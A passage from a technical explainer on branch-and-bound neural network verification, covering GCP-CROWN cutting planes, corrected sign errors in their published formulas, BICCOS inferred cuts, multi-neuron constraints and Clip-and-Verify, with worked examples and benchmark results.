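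Ferrari and colleagues also use the optimized multipliers to choose which neurons to split. A positive multiplier after optimization indicates that the minimum lies on the boundary of its cut. In the example, λ = 1 and the minimum is at x1 = x2 = 1, where ẑ2 − ẑ1 = 1. A neuron with large entries in λᵀG or λᵀH strongly affects the bound through such cuts, so MN-BaB gives it a high branching score.

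A split constraint is a cut with a single non-zero entry in H. In the example, z1 ≤ 0 gives the row H = (1, 0) with d = 0, and step 3 adds λ to the coefficient of z1, just as β-CROWN adds β. For z1 ≥ 0, the entry is −1. The verifier still has to make the neuron's ReLU linear.

### Why the indicators have to stay

The triangle relaxation has no δ, so it cannot express a cut that contains one. In the example,

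x2 + ẑ2 − δ2 ≤ 1

is such a cut. If the second neuron is active, then δ2 = 1 and ẑ2 = 2x1 − x2, so the left side is 2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, the left side is just x2. The triangle LP's optimum violates the cut. With z2 = 1 and ẑ2 = 2, the inequalities ẑ2 ≤ 3δ2 and ẑ2 ≤ z2 + 3(1 − δ2) from the MIP force δ2 to be 2/3, and the left side is 7/3.

Adding those two inequalities in the one proportion that cancels δ2 gives the triangle's upper side. When a cut also contains δ2, the best proportion changes. For a single cut, we can eliminate δ2 by hand. Adding a third of the second inequality to the cut gives ẑ2 ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x1 − x2, which involves only the inputs and ẑ2. But in general, eliminating an indicator means pairing every inequality that bounds it from above with every one that bounds it from below, and the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. Zhang and colleagues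 therefore keep δ in the LP, relaxed to the interval from 0 to 1, and adjust the proportions during propagation.

### The closed form for an unstable neuron

Consider one unstable neuron when the backward pass reaches it. Write q for its entry in λᵀQ, and suppose its adjusted coefficient Â is negative, so that Â = −C with C > 0. The bound then contains

−Cẑ + qδ,

and the task is to find a linear function of z that never exceeds it. Attach a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to ẑ ≤ uδ and a multiplier π ≥ 0 to ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Adding both terms gives

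(γ + π − C)ẑ − πz + lπ + (q − uγ − lπ)δ.

The coefficient of ẑ has to vanish, so γ + π = C. The indicator can still take any value from 0 to 1. Its worst value is 0 if its coefficient is positive and 1 if the coefficient is negative, which leaves the line

−πz + lπ − max(0, uγ + lπ − q).

Every π from 0 to C gives a valid line. Lemma A.1 of the GCP-CROWN paper finds the one with the largest constant. After substituting γ = C − π, the constant is uπ − uC + q as long as π is below (uC − q)/(u − l), and lπ from there on. It first rises, because u is positive, and then falls, because l is negative. The best π is at the turning point, or at the nearest end of the interval from 0 to C if the turning point lies outside it:

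| Condition | Best π | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| q ≥ uC | 0 | 0 |
| lC ≤ q ≤ uC | (uC − q)/(u − l) | l(uC − q)/(u − l) |
| q ≤ lC | C | q |

For a neuron with l = −2, u = 2 and C = 1, the formulas give these lines:

| λᵀQ | Best π | Constant | Line below −ẑ + λᵀQ·δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25z − 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5z − 1 |
| −1 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75z − 1.5 |
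| −3 | 1 | −3 | −z − 3 |

The row for q = 0 is the upper side of the triangle, as in CROWN. In the middle case, the line joins the values that the real neuron produces at its two extremes. At z = −2 the neuron is inactive, so −ẑ + qδ is 0. At z = 2 it is active, and the value is −2 + q. A positive q raises the right end of the line and a negative q lowers it. When q reaches 2, the line is flat. When q falls below −2, the value at z = 0 with δ = 1 determines the bound, and the constant equals q.

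If Â is zero or positive, the bound uses the lower line αz as before, with γ = π = 0. The indicator δ is then independent of the neuron's value, so the bound uses the worse of δ = 0 and δ = 1, which contributes min(0, q).

With these rules, propagation can use the cut x2 + ẑ2 − δ2 ≤ 1. Take λ = 3/8. The coefficient of ẑ2 becomes −5/8, so C = 5/8, and q = −3/8. The bounds on z2 are −3 and 3, which gives π = 3/8 and the constant −9/8. With the slope α = 3/8 for the first neuron,

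f ≥ (3/4)(x1 − x2) − (3/8)(2x1 − x2) + (3/8)x2 − 9/8 + 1.75 − 3/8 = 0.25.

All the input terms cancel, and the bound of 0.25 proves the property. This bound equals the optimum of the LP with this cut, attained at x1 = x2 = 0 with ẑ2 = 1.5 and δ2 = 0.5.

### Sign errors in the printed formulas

Theorem 3.1 in the original paper gives uC + λᵀQ, but the correct expression is uC − λᵀQ. Lemma A.1 has the right sign. Its symbol q stands for −λᵀQ, and the minus sign was dropped when q was substituted into the theorem. Anyone implementing the method should therefore derive the signs from the lemma.

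The printed sign makes the cases disagree where they meet. For the neuron above, the first and second cases both cover λᵀQ = 2, but the constant is 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The printed formula can also produce false bounds. For λᵀQ = −1, it gives the line −0.25z − 0.5, which equals −1 at z = 2. An active neuron with z = 2 has −ẑ − δ = −3, which is below the line, so the line is not a lower bound. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* restates the theorem with the correct sign.

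Both papers have another sign error. They start the propagation from −1 instead of 1, so all their coefficients are the negatives of the ones used here, and an unstable neuron with Â ≥ 0 should pass on −αÂ. But with the papers' own definitions of the negative part of a number, both printed formulas give +αÂ. The constraints used to derive these formulas contain the multiplier of ẑ ≥ z with a minus sign, which gives −αÂ, in agreement with CROWN. The signs of the H, G and d terms match in the two papers and agree with the steps above.

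### Why the best multipliers may miss the LP optimum

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN's bound, with the best slopes and multipliers, equals the optimum of the LP with split constraints. GCP-CROWN's bound is always valid, but it may be below the optimum of the LP with the same cuts, even with the best α and λ.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the closed form, which sets π and γ to maximize the constant that one neuron contributes. But π also determines the coefficient of z, which affects every earlier layer, and the closed form does not account for that effect. They note that a verifier would have to optimize π and γ as well to reach the theoretical optimum.

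The closed form can give a looser bound than the LP. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], a neuron has z = x, and propagation has reached the expression −x, in which ẑ has coefficient 0. Suppose the verifier also has the inequality δ ≤ 0, which means that the neuron is inactive. In the LP, δ = 0 forces ẑ = 0, and then ẑ ≥ x forces x ≤ 0, so the minimum of −x is 0. GCP-CROWN adds λδ to the expression. Since C = 0, it sets γ = π = 0, the indicator takes the value 0, and the term vanishes, so the bound is −1 for every λ.

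The multipliers that reach the LP's optimum are easy to find. With λ = 1, γ = 1 for ẑ ≤ δ, and a multiplier of 1 for ẑ ≥ x,

−x + δ + (ẑ − δ) + (x − ẑ) = 0.

This solution uses both an upper and a lower inequality of the same neuron. The proof of Theorem 3.1 excludes such combinations on the grounds that both inequalities can hold with equality only in rare situations. This is true for the triangle, whose upper side meets the lower ones only at the corners. When δ is added as a variable, both can also hold with equality at points other than corners. For example, with l = −2 and u = 2, the point z = 1, ẑ = 1, δ = 0.5 satisfies both ẑ ≥ z and ẑ ≤ uδ with equality.

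Dividing C differently between π and γ cannot compensate for this. For every z between l and u, the closed form already gives the highest line that any division of C allows, so another division can help only if propagation allows values of z outside that interval. To gain more, the verifier has to let γ + π exceed C and balance the excess with multipliers on the lower inequalities, which would add free variables for every unstable neuron in every subproblem.

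The form of a constraint can therefore affect the bound. In the LP, δ ≤ 0 and z ≤ 0 have the same effect. In bound propagation, if the verifier writes the condition as z ≤ 0, with an entry in H, the expression becomes −x + λx and the bound is 0 at λ = 1. Writing it as δ ≤ 0, with an entry in Q, does not improve the bound in this example.

The loss does not affect completeness. With λ = 0 the method reduces to β-CROWN, and once the search has split every unstable neuron, no neuron needs the closed form.

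### When branching fixes an indicator

Theorem 3.1 divides neurons into active, inactive and unstable ones, and only the unstable ones have an indicator, δ. This works before branching, but when the search splits an unstable neuron, its δ becomes a constant, 1 or 0, while the cuts still contain it. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the original formula can then give incorrect results.

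The example shows how this could happen. Take the cut x2 + ẑ2 − δ2 ≤ 1 and split the second neuron as active. If a program now applies the rule for active neurons, which has no term for Q, it drops −λδ2. With λ = 0.5 and the slope α = 0.5 for the first neuron, it computes

f ≥ (x1 − x2) − (2x1 − x2) + 1.75 + 0.5(x2 + 2x1 − x2 − 1) = 1.25.

This is false, because f is 0.75 at x1 = x2 = 1, a point within the case. Including the missing term, which is −0.5 because δ2 = 1, gives the correct bound of 0.75. If the network's output constant were 0.75 instead of 1.75, f would be −0.25 at that point, but the faulty bound would be 0.25 and would wrongly verify that f is positive.

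One remedy is to rewrite the cuts. In this case, substituting δ2 = 1 turns the cut into x2 + ẑ2 ≤ 2. But every subproblem has its own splits, so every subproblem would need its own version of every cut. BICCOS avoids this with an extended theorem, numbered 3.2, that leaves the cuts alone and changes the treatment of the split neurons. In the signs used here, its rules are:

| Neuron | Coefficient of z | Constant |
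|---|---|---|
| Always active | Â + λᵀH | 0 |
| Split as active | Â + λᵀH − μ | λᵀQ |
| Always inactive | λᵀH | 0 |
| Split as inactive | λᵀH + τ | 0 |
| Unstable, Â ≥ 0 | αÂ + λᵀH | min(0, λᵀQ) |
| Unstable, Â < 0 | −π + λᵀH | from the closed form |

The constants follow from the known values of δ. An active split contributes λᵀQ whatever its sign, and an inactive split contributes nothing. Like β, the new multipliers μ ≥ 0 and τ ≥ 0 enforce z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 directly in the coefficients of z, so the split doesn't depend on a term with δ. In the small case above, adding δ ≤ 0 as a cut didn't improve the bound. Treating the neuron as split instead gives −x + τx, and the bound reaches 0 at τ = 1.

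All subproblems can now share one set of matrices H, G and Q. Each subproblem needs only its own multipliers and a list of the neurons split and the direction of each split. A program can stack the vectors λ of a batch as rows and multiply them by the shared matrices, as it does with the network's weights. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this method with GCP-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues list both among its techniques in the 2026 competition.

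Sharing also lets a split affect neurons that the search has not yet reached. Suppose the cut δa + δb ≥ 1 requires at least one of two neurons to be active. In the general form, it has −1 in Q for both neurons and d = −1, so it adds λ(1 − δa − δb) to the bound. If the search splits neuron a as inactive, λ(1 − δb) remains. Let neuron b be unstable with l = −2, u = 2 and C = 1. At λ = 2, its entry in λᵀQ is −2, so the closed form gives the line −z − 2, and adding the constant λ = 2 gives −z. This is the exact contribution of an active neuron, and it replaces the triangle's −0.5z − 1 even though the search has not split neuron b.

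## Where the cuts come from

The cut ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 1 came from inspecting the example's weights by hand, which is not feasible for a network with thousands of neurons. GCP-CROWN cannot find cuts itself, so it needs another procedure to supply useful ones within the time limit, which is often a few minutes.

### Cuts from a MIP solver

General MIP solvers have long generated cuts by using the fact that some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a solver has derived 2δa + 2δb ≤ 3 for two ReLU indicators. Dividing by 2 gives δa + δb ≤ 1.5, and since δa + δb must be a whole number, δa + δb ≤ 1. The new inequality excludes points such as δa = δb = 0.75, which the LP allowed. Two standard families, Gomory cuts and mixed integer rounding cuts, extend this rounding to inequalities that also contain continuous variables, such as the neurons' values.

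Zhang and colleagues turned to MIP solvers because the best verifiers timed out on some problems that a MIP solver solved fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. The solver visited far fewer subproblems than the verifiers. Its advantage came from the cuts it generated before branching, but it used a slow LP method to bound each subproblem. Zhang and colleagues therefore took the cuts from the solver and used GCP-CROWN to compute the bounds.

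The verifier encodes the network and the property as a mixed-integer program (MIP) and passes it to CPLEX, a commercial solver, with branching switched off. Gurobi is usually faster on verification problems but cannot export its cuts. CPLEX runs on the CPU, with a separate solver for each rival label, while branch and bound starts on the GPU without waiting for it. In every iteration, the verifier collects any new cuts and adds them to the matrices H, G and Q. Until the first cuts arrive, it computes the same bounds as β-CROWN.

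CPLEX generates its cuts for the original, unsplit problem. Every subproblem contains a subset of the original inputs, so cuts that hold for all inputs also hold there, and the whole search can use one set of cuts. However, these cuts cannot take advantage of the splits.

Because the cuts accumulate, Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order. Most verifiers start with the subproblems that have the lowest bounds. When there are more subproblems than fit in one batch, GCP-CROWN instead starts with those that have the highest bounds, which need few cuts or none. Splitting the hardest subproblems early would create many descendants, all of which the verifier would still have to process once stronger cuts arrived. For the same reason, GCP-CROWN starts with the rival label that is closest to a proof, which gives CPLEX more time on the others.

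Zhang and colleagues examined what CPLEX contributes on oval21, a benchmark of 30 CIFAR-10 problems with nine rival labels each, or 270 properties in total. Bound propagation with optimized slopes could directly prove 231 of these, which they removed, leaving 39.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cuts per property | 1,683 on average (318 to 4,162) |
| Mean lower bound without cuts or branching | −2.54 |
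| Improvement from cuts, without branching | 0.51 on average (0.04 to 1.54) |
| Properties proved without branching | 4 of 39 |
| Total number of cuts | 65,647 |
| Cuts that span several layers | 65,301 |
| Cuts with a ReLU indicator | 65,647 |
| Cuts with an input variable | 65,197 |
| Cuts with a post-activation | 51,617 |
| Cuts with a pre-activation | 23,600 |

On average, the cuts close about a fifth of the gap between the initial bound and zero. Most of these properties still need branching, but the same cuts are available in every subproblem.

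Every cut contains an indicator, so earlier propagation methods could not have used any of them in this form. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the number of multi-layer cuts that single-layer constraints are not the best choice in general. That evidence is weaker, because the counts include every cut CPLEX generated, whether or not it raised the bounds. Zhang and colleagues also chose oval21 because the method works especially well there.

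The approach fails on large networks because CPLEX must first solve the LP relaxation of the whole network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports tests on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers with between 5.4 million and more than 30 million parameters. CPLEX could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds, so the average number of cuts was zero on both benchmarks. The verifier therefore used the same bounds as β-CROWN and took a few seconds longer.

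### Cuts from proved subproblems

BICCOS avoids the MIP solver by taking its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Ordinary branch and bound discards a subproblem after proving it, but BICCOS first records which combination of splits led to the proof.

Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. A counterexample, if there is one, must then have at least one of these neurons active:

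δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

For the general case, let Z₊ be the set of neurons that the proved subproblem splits as active, and Z₋ the set it splits as inactive. For any input, the number of these splits that it agrees with is

Σ over Z₊ of δⱼ + Σ over Z₋ of (1 − δⱼ).

Inside the subproblem this number is |Z₊| + |Z₋|. Any other combination of signs differs in at least one place, so the number is at most |Z₊| + |Z₋| − 1. Subtracting |Z₋| from both sides gives the cut:

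Σ over Z₊ of δⱼ − Σ over Z₋ of δⱼ ≤ |Z₊| − 1.

With no active splits and two inactive ones, this is −δ1 − δ3 ≤ −1, the inequality above. All the coefficients belong in Q. The search later splits some of the same neurons, so BICCOS needed the extended rules for fixed indicators.

Satisfiability solvers learn similar facts and store them as logical clauses. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares BICCOS with PICID, which derives such combinations by a different mechanism in Marabou, a verifier based on a satisfiability solver. In a purely logical search, the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active" has no effect until the search fixes one of the two as inactive, which forces the other to be active. A linear cut also restricts fractional values of δ1 and δ3, so it can raise the bound of a subproblem in which neither neuron is split.

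### Cuts that exclude real inputs

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* calls these combinations infeasible and the cuts globally valid. "Infeasible" here means that a combination contains no counterexample, though it may contain many ordinary inputs.

Suppose the verifier splits the example's second neuron first. The bound for the case z2 ≥ 0 is 0.75, which proves that case, so BICCOS adds the cut δ2 ≤ 0. But every input with z2 > 0, including the corner x1 = x2 = 1, violates this inequality. It is therefore not a cut in the strict sense, which must hold for all real behavior of the network.

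It does hold for every input with f ≤ 0. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines this weaker kind of validity. A set of constraints is a lemma derived from a verification query if every allowed input that produces an unsafe output satisfies the constraints.

Because of this difference, the computed bound can exceed the true minimum of f. With the cut δ2 ≤ 0, the multiplier λ = 3 and the slope α = 0 for the first neuron, bound propagation over the whole square returns 1.75, while the true minimum is 0.75. The conclusion that f is positive is still correct, because every input with f below 1.75 belongs to the case the verifier has already proved.

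In general, a positive bound obtained with such cuts guarantees only that f is positive. A negative bound is still a valid lower bound for its subproblem, since f is positive at every input the cuts exclude.

BICCOS also uses earlier cuts to prove new subproblems, then derives further cuts from those subproblems. Each proof relies only on cuts that were already derived, so the reasoning isn't circular. The verifier proved the first subproblem without inferred cuts, so any counterexample satisfies the first cut. It therefore can't lie in a subproblem proved using that cut, so it also satisfies the second cut, and the same argument applies to each later cut.

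An inferred cut is tied to one property because its proof depends on f, which changes when the verifier moves on to another rival label. The cut ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 1, by contrast, depends only on the network and the input box, so it can be reused for any output property.

Inferred cuts can sometimes be reused between related problems. If a combination of neuron splits contains no counterexample in a large input box, it contains none in a smaller box inside it, as long as the property stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses conflicts from earlier queries to prune the search in later ones.

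### Strengthening the cuts

An inferred cut is useless at first in the tree that produced it. Every other open subproblem already satisfies the cut, because it took the opposite side from the proved subproblem at the recorded split where the two separated. For example, after a first split on neuron 1, every subproblem on the active side has δ1 = 1, so δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1 already holds.

BICCOS strengthens the cut by removing splits that were unnecessary for the proof. The shorter cut implies the longer one. For example, δ1 ≤ 0 implies δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, because δ2 is at most 1. A cut on k neurons excludes one in 2ᵏ of all sign combinations, so shortening a cut from 20 neurons to 10 raises the excluded share from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

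To decide which splits to remove, BICCOS gives each one an influence score, the amount the lower bound rose when the search introduced that split. It keeps every split whose multiplier, μ or τ, is positive. Of the others, it drops those with scores below a threshold, set at the 50th percentile in the experiments. It then recomputes the bound without the dropped splits and adds the shorter cut only if the proof still succeeds.

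This check is necessary even though the dropped splits all had a multiplier of zero. A zero multiplier means only that the bound does not use the constraint z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. The split also replaced the neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact line, and removing the split brings the triangle back, which can loosen the bound.

The example shows both effects. Suppose the verifier keeps the old intermediate bounds and splits the first neuron, which leaves a bound of −0.25 on both sides. It then splits the second neuron in the case z1 ≥ 0. The subproblem with both neurons active has a bound of 0.75, with both multipliers at zero, and gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. The cut doesn't help in the remaining case, z1 ≤ 0, because δ1 is already 0 there.

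The first split did not improve the bound, so its score is 0. The second raised the bound by 1, so BICCOS drops the first. The bound for z2 ≥ 0 alone is still 0.75, so the shorter cut δ2 ≤ 0 passes the check. Dropping the second split instead would have returned the bound to −0.25, and the check would have failed.

In the case z1 ≤ 0, the new cut raises the best bound to −0.25 + 2λ/3 for multipliers λ up to 3, so any λ in that range above 0.375 proves the case without another split. In a network this small, the check takes as much work as the cut saves, but in a large search a single cut can help thousands of open subproblems.

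BICCOS can repeat the procedure to shorten a cut further, but the experiments used only one round, during the first 40 iterations of the search. It also merges pairs of cuts where possible. For example, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0 together imply δ1 ≤ 0, because neuron 1 cannot be active whether neuron 2 is active or inactive.

Cuts from subproblems near the root start out short. BICCOS therefore searches breadth-first, handling subproblems with few splits before deeper ones. Without shared cuts, the order has little effect on the total work, and verifiers tend to search depth-first because it makes memory access slightly more efficient.

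### Searching several trees

Even without strengthening, a cut can be useful in a different tree, because the open subproblems there may not have taken the opposite side of any of its splits. BICCOS therefore grows several shallow trees that start with different splits before the main search. A cut from one tree applies to all of them and may help prove their subproblems, which then yield more cuts.

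In the experiments, this stage lasted five rounds. Each round took the 50 subproblems with the highest lower bounds and produced 400 new ones. BICCOS then kept the tree it had expanded most often, on the assumption that its bounds were closest to a proof. It continued the ordinary search from that tree, using the cuts from all the trees.

The extra trees took about 2 to 10 seconds per problem. Strengthening added 3 to 20 seconds on hard problems that needed a few hundred iterations. This extra time can outweigh the benefit if the time limit is short or plain β-CROWN would have finished almost immediately.

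*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* tested these components separately on ten benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of problems verified on five of those benchmarks. "Inferred cuts" includes strengthening. The automatic version turns the extra trees and the MIP cuts on or off based on problem size.

| Benchmark | No cuts | MIP cuts | Inferred cuts | Inferred cuts, several trees | Automatic |
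|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Inferred cuts improved results over the version without cuts on all ten benchmarks. They work well alongside the MIP solver's cuts but do not replace them on small networks, as the results for oval22 show. On the two benchmarks with large networks, where CPLEX produced no cuts, BICCOS found about 130 per problem, but the gain was only 2.5 to 3 percentage points.

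The evidence for the multi-tree search is much weaker. The paper credits it with a significant improvement and cites the 54.5 percent on CNN-B-Adv, but that result comes from the automatic version, which can also use MIP cuts. Adding only the extra trees improved the result on two of the ten benchmarks, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on four. Each difference amounts to one or two problems, so these results may not be strong evidence for or against the search.

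The effect of cuts on the average number of subproblems visited varies by network. On CNN-A-Adv for CIFAR-10, the average fell from 63,810 without cuts to 18,614 with 169 inferred cuts, 28,559 with 353 MIP cuts, and 9,903 with the automatic version. On TinyImageNet, inferred cuts barely changed it (907 to 903), and on one CIFAR-10 network it rose from 1,566 to 26,609. It may have risen because the averages cover only verified problems, and the version with cuts verified more of them, probably including harder ones.

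Another experiment isolated the quality of the cuts from the speed of the GPU. It passed the cuts that BICCOS had found to a MIP solver and compared the result with Venus2, a verifier that also uses a MIP solver and derives constraints of a similar form from dependencies between neurons. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster on all four benchmarks tested.

### Constraints on groups of neurons

A verifier can also derive constraints directly from the layers, before it has proved any subproblem. For example, the cut ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 1 follows from z2 − z1 ≤ 1, a joint limit on two pre-activations that their separate intervals, [−2, 2] and [−3, 3], do not imply.

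MN-BaB, the verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, obtains such constraints from PRIMA, an earlier method that takes small groups of ReLUs in the same layer and approximates the smallest convex region containing all their joint inputs and outputs. The resulting inequalities hold for every allowed input, so MN-BaB can use them throughout the search.

PRIMA is part of ERAN, a verifier that uses LP and MIP solvers on the CPU. MN-BaB replaces these solvers with gradient ascent on the multipliers, which runs on the GPU. For each subproblem, it first computes a plain bound and then refines it.

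Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using two networks with the same architecture. ResNet6-B was trained with heavy regularization, which makes a network easier to verify, and ResNet6-A with only weak regularization.

| Version of MN-BaB | ResNet6-A verified | Mean time | ResNet6-B verified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branching, no group constraints | 30% | 0.4 s | 58% | 0.7 s |
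| No branching, group constraints | 39% | 13.2 s | 61% | 4.1 s |
| BaBSR branching, no group constraints | 42% | 247.1 s | 61% | 78.3 s |
| BaBSR branching, group constraints | 47% | 212.8 s | 63% | 65.5 s |
| MN-BaB's own branching, group constraints | 55% | 170.7 s | 67% | 37.8 s |

Without branching, the group constraints raise the mean time on ResNet6-A from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. With branching, they save time overall because the verifier needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to reach the same bound. With BaBSR branching, adding the constraints lets the verifier verify five more images on ResNet6-A and two more on ResNet6-B.

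The last row combines the constraint-based branching scores with an estimate of how much computation each split requires. When MN-BaB splits a neuron, it recomputes the intermediate bounds in all later layers, so a split near the input takes much more work than one near the output. The verifier divides each neuron's score by the estimated number of arithmetic operations and splits the neuron with the highest result.

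These calculations also take a lot of memory. On ResNet6-A, the batch size ranged from 4 to 100 subproblems depending on the layer of the split, far fewer than the thousands that β-CROWN can process at once. MN-BaB therefore relies on each bound being much tighter. On several smaller, established benchmark networks, however, ERAN verified more images than MN-BaB or any other branch-and-bound verifier in the comparison.

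### Constraints on selected neurons only

The number of possible groups grows with the network, and most may contribute little. Shmuel and Katz therefore generate constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, all in one layer. They select these neurons by adapting a heuristic for choosing splits, because a neuron worth splitting is one whose relaxation loosens the bound.

For the selected neurons, their method considers inequalities of the form

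Σ εⱼ(ẑⱼ − wⱼzⱼ) ≤ d,

where each εⱼ is −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them are non-zero, and the slopes wⱼ come from the lines above or below the activation functions. For n neurons there are 3ⁿ − 2n − 1 such sign patterns: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. This growth is the reason for stopping at three.

To find the smallest d that is provably large enough, the method treats the left side as the output of a network and bounds it by propagation, with multipliers for the constraints it has already found. It repeats this for every combination of active and inactive states of the selected neurons and uses the weakest bound.

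This procedure can recover the cut in the example. With signs (−1, 1) and slopes of zero, the left side is ẑ2 − ẑ1. Plain propagation shows only that it is at most 2, and the triangle LP's optimum satisfies that. Splitting both neurons gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | ẑ2 − ẑ1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | x1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | 2x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | x2 − x1 | 0 |
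| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The largest value is 1, which gives ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 1. The second row depends on the condition z1 ≤ 0. Without a split multiplier to enforce it, propagation would return 3 for that case, and splitting would not improve the constraint. Shmuel and Katz's method also handles activation functions other than ReLU, and they leave combining it with β-CROWN's multipliers to future work.

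Once it has the constraints, the program uses Gurobi to solve LPs that tighten the bounds on individual neurons, and Marabou starts its search from these bounds. Generating new constraints in every subproblem would take too long, so later steps use ordinary bound propagation. The constraints affect the search only through the initial bounds l and u, whereas MN-BaB enforces its constraints in every subproblem.

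Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries for six fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. Marabou solved 202 with its standard bounds and 301 with constraints on selected neurons. When the program generated constraints for nearly all neurons, Marabou solved only 94, because computing them took so long.

Selection was not always better. On one network with multiplication and softmax operations, the full set of constraints solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29. But the full set took an average of 6,485 seconds per solved query, compared with 54 for the selective version.

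About two thirds of the overall gain came from the largest network tested, which had eight layers of 100 neurons. On that network, the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. All the tests ran on dual-core machines without GPUs. Shmuel and Katz did not compare their method with PRIMA or β-CROWN, so it is unknown whether selecting a few neurons would also help a verifier that can already process thousands of subproblems at once.

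## Shrinking domains with split constraints, and branching beyond ReLU

Shmuel and Katz tighten the intermediate bounds once, before the search begins. The search then adds split constraints that could tighten them again in every subproblem. β-CROWN can do this with the extra multipliers β′, but usually does not because the backward passes take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* tightens the triangles with much less computation because it reuses linear functions that bound propagation has already produced.

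### Split constraints as inequalities on the input

To find the limits l and u of a neuron, propagation first computes one linear function of the input that lies below z and another that lies above it:

a·x + c ≤ z ≤ a′·x + c′.

β-CROWN needs only the two numbers l and u from this step. Clipping also keeps the functions. If the search imposes z ≤ 0, every input in the subproblem must satisfy a·x + c ≤ 0. If it imposes z ≥ 0, every input must satisfy a′·x + c′ ≥ 0. In the first hidden layer both functions equal z, so these inequalities are exactly the split constraints. In later layers they are weaker, because relaxation error lets through some inputs that violate the split.

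The output gives another inequality. Suppose propagation gives f ≥ a·x + c, but this bound's minimum over the box is negative. The property holds wherever a·x + c is positive, so a counterexample can only lie where a·x + c ≤ 0. Like the cuts inferred in BICCOS, this inequality may exclude real inputs but never a counterexample. *Clip-and-Verify* uses output inequalities when the verifier divides the input box, and split inequalities when it splits neurons.

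### Relaxed clipping

The simpler of the two algorithms shrinks the input box. Given a·x + c ≤ 0 and a coordinate with aᵢ > 0, the other coordinates leave the most room for xᵢ when every other term aⱼxⱼ is as small as the box allows. Therefore

xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σ min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other coordinates. A negative aᵢ gives a lower limit in the same way. For one inequality, the result is the smallest box that contains all the permitted inputs. With several, the program applies each one to the original box in parallel and keeps the tightest limits.

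It then recomputes every neuron's l and u without a new backward pass, by minimizing and maximizing the stored functions over the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while repeating the propagation could take 10 seconds.

In the example, the slope α = 0.5 gave f ≥ −0.5x2 + 0.25, which is positive wherever x2 < 0.5. Only the strip with x2 from 0.5 to 1 remains, a quarter of the square. There z1 lies in [−2, 0.5] and z2 in [−3, 1.5], so the upper side of the second triangle is (z2 + 3)/3. With α = 1/3, a second propagation gives

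f ≥ (2/3)(x1 − x2) − (2x1 − x2)/3 − 1 + 1.75 = 0.75 − x2/3,

which is at least 0.41. This proves the property without any split. The actual search loop halves the box first and then clips both halves with the inequality from their parent, which often removes more than clipping the parent would.

The neuron split z1 ≤ 0 shows the weakness of this method. The inequality x1 ≤ x2 removes half of the square, but the remaining half touches all four sides, so the smallest box around it is the whole square.

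Clipping can also reveal contradictory splits. In the earlier example, the splits x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5 give x a lower limit above its upper limit, so the verifier can drop the subproblem without any gradient steps on β.

### Complete clipping

The second algorithm leaves the box alone and tightens one neuron's bound directly. To raise the lower bound of a·x + c under the condition g·x + h ≤ 0, it attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 and minimizes over the box. With centre x₀ and half-widths εⱼ, the result is

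D(β) = (a + βg)·x₀ − Σ εⱼ|aⱼ + βgⱼ| + c + βh.

This is the β-CROWN bound with a single unknown. D is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints at β = −aⱼ/gⱼ. The program sorts the breakpoints, adds up the slopes, and takes the point where D stops rising. If the condition is satisfiable, this gives the exact optimum without a step size or iterations. For n inputs, the running time grows as n log n.

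For the upper bound of z2 in the case z1 ≤ 0, the breakpoints are β′ = 1 and β′ = 2. The program selects β′ = 1 directly, which gives the exact limit z2 ≤ 1. Starting from zero, 20 Adam steps only lowered the bound to about 1.34. With the exact limit, one split is enough for the proof, as it was with optimized intermediate bounds.

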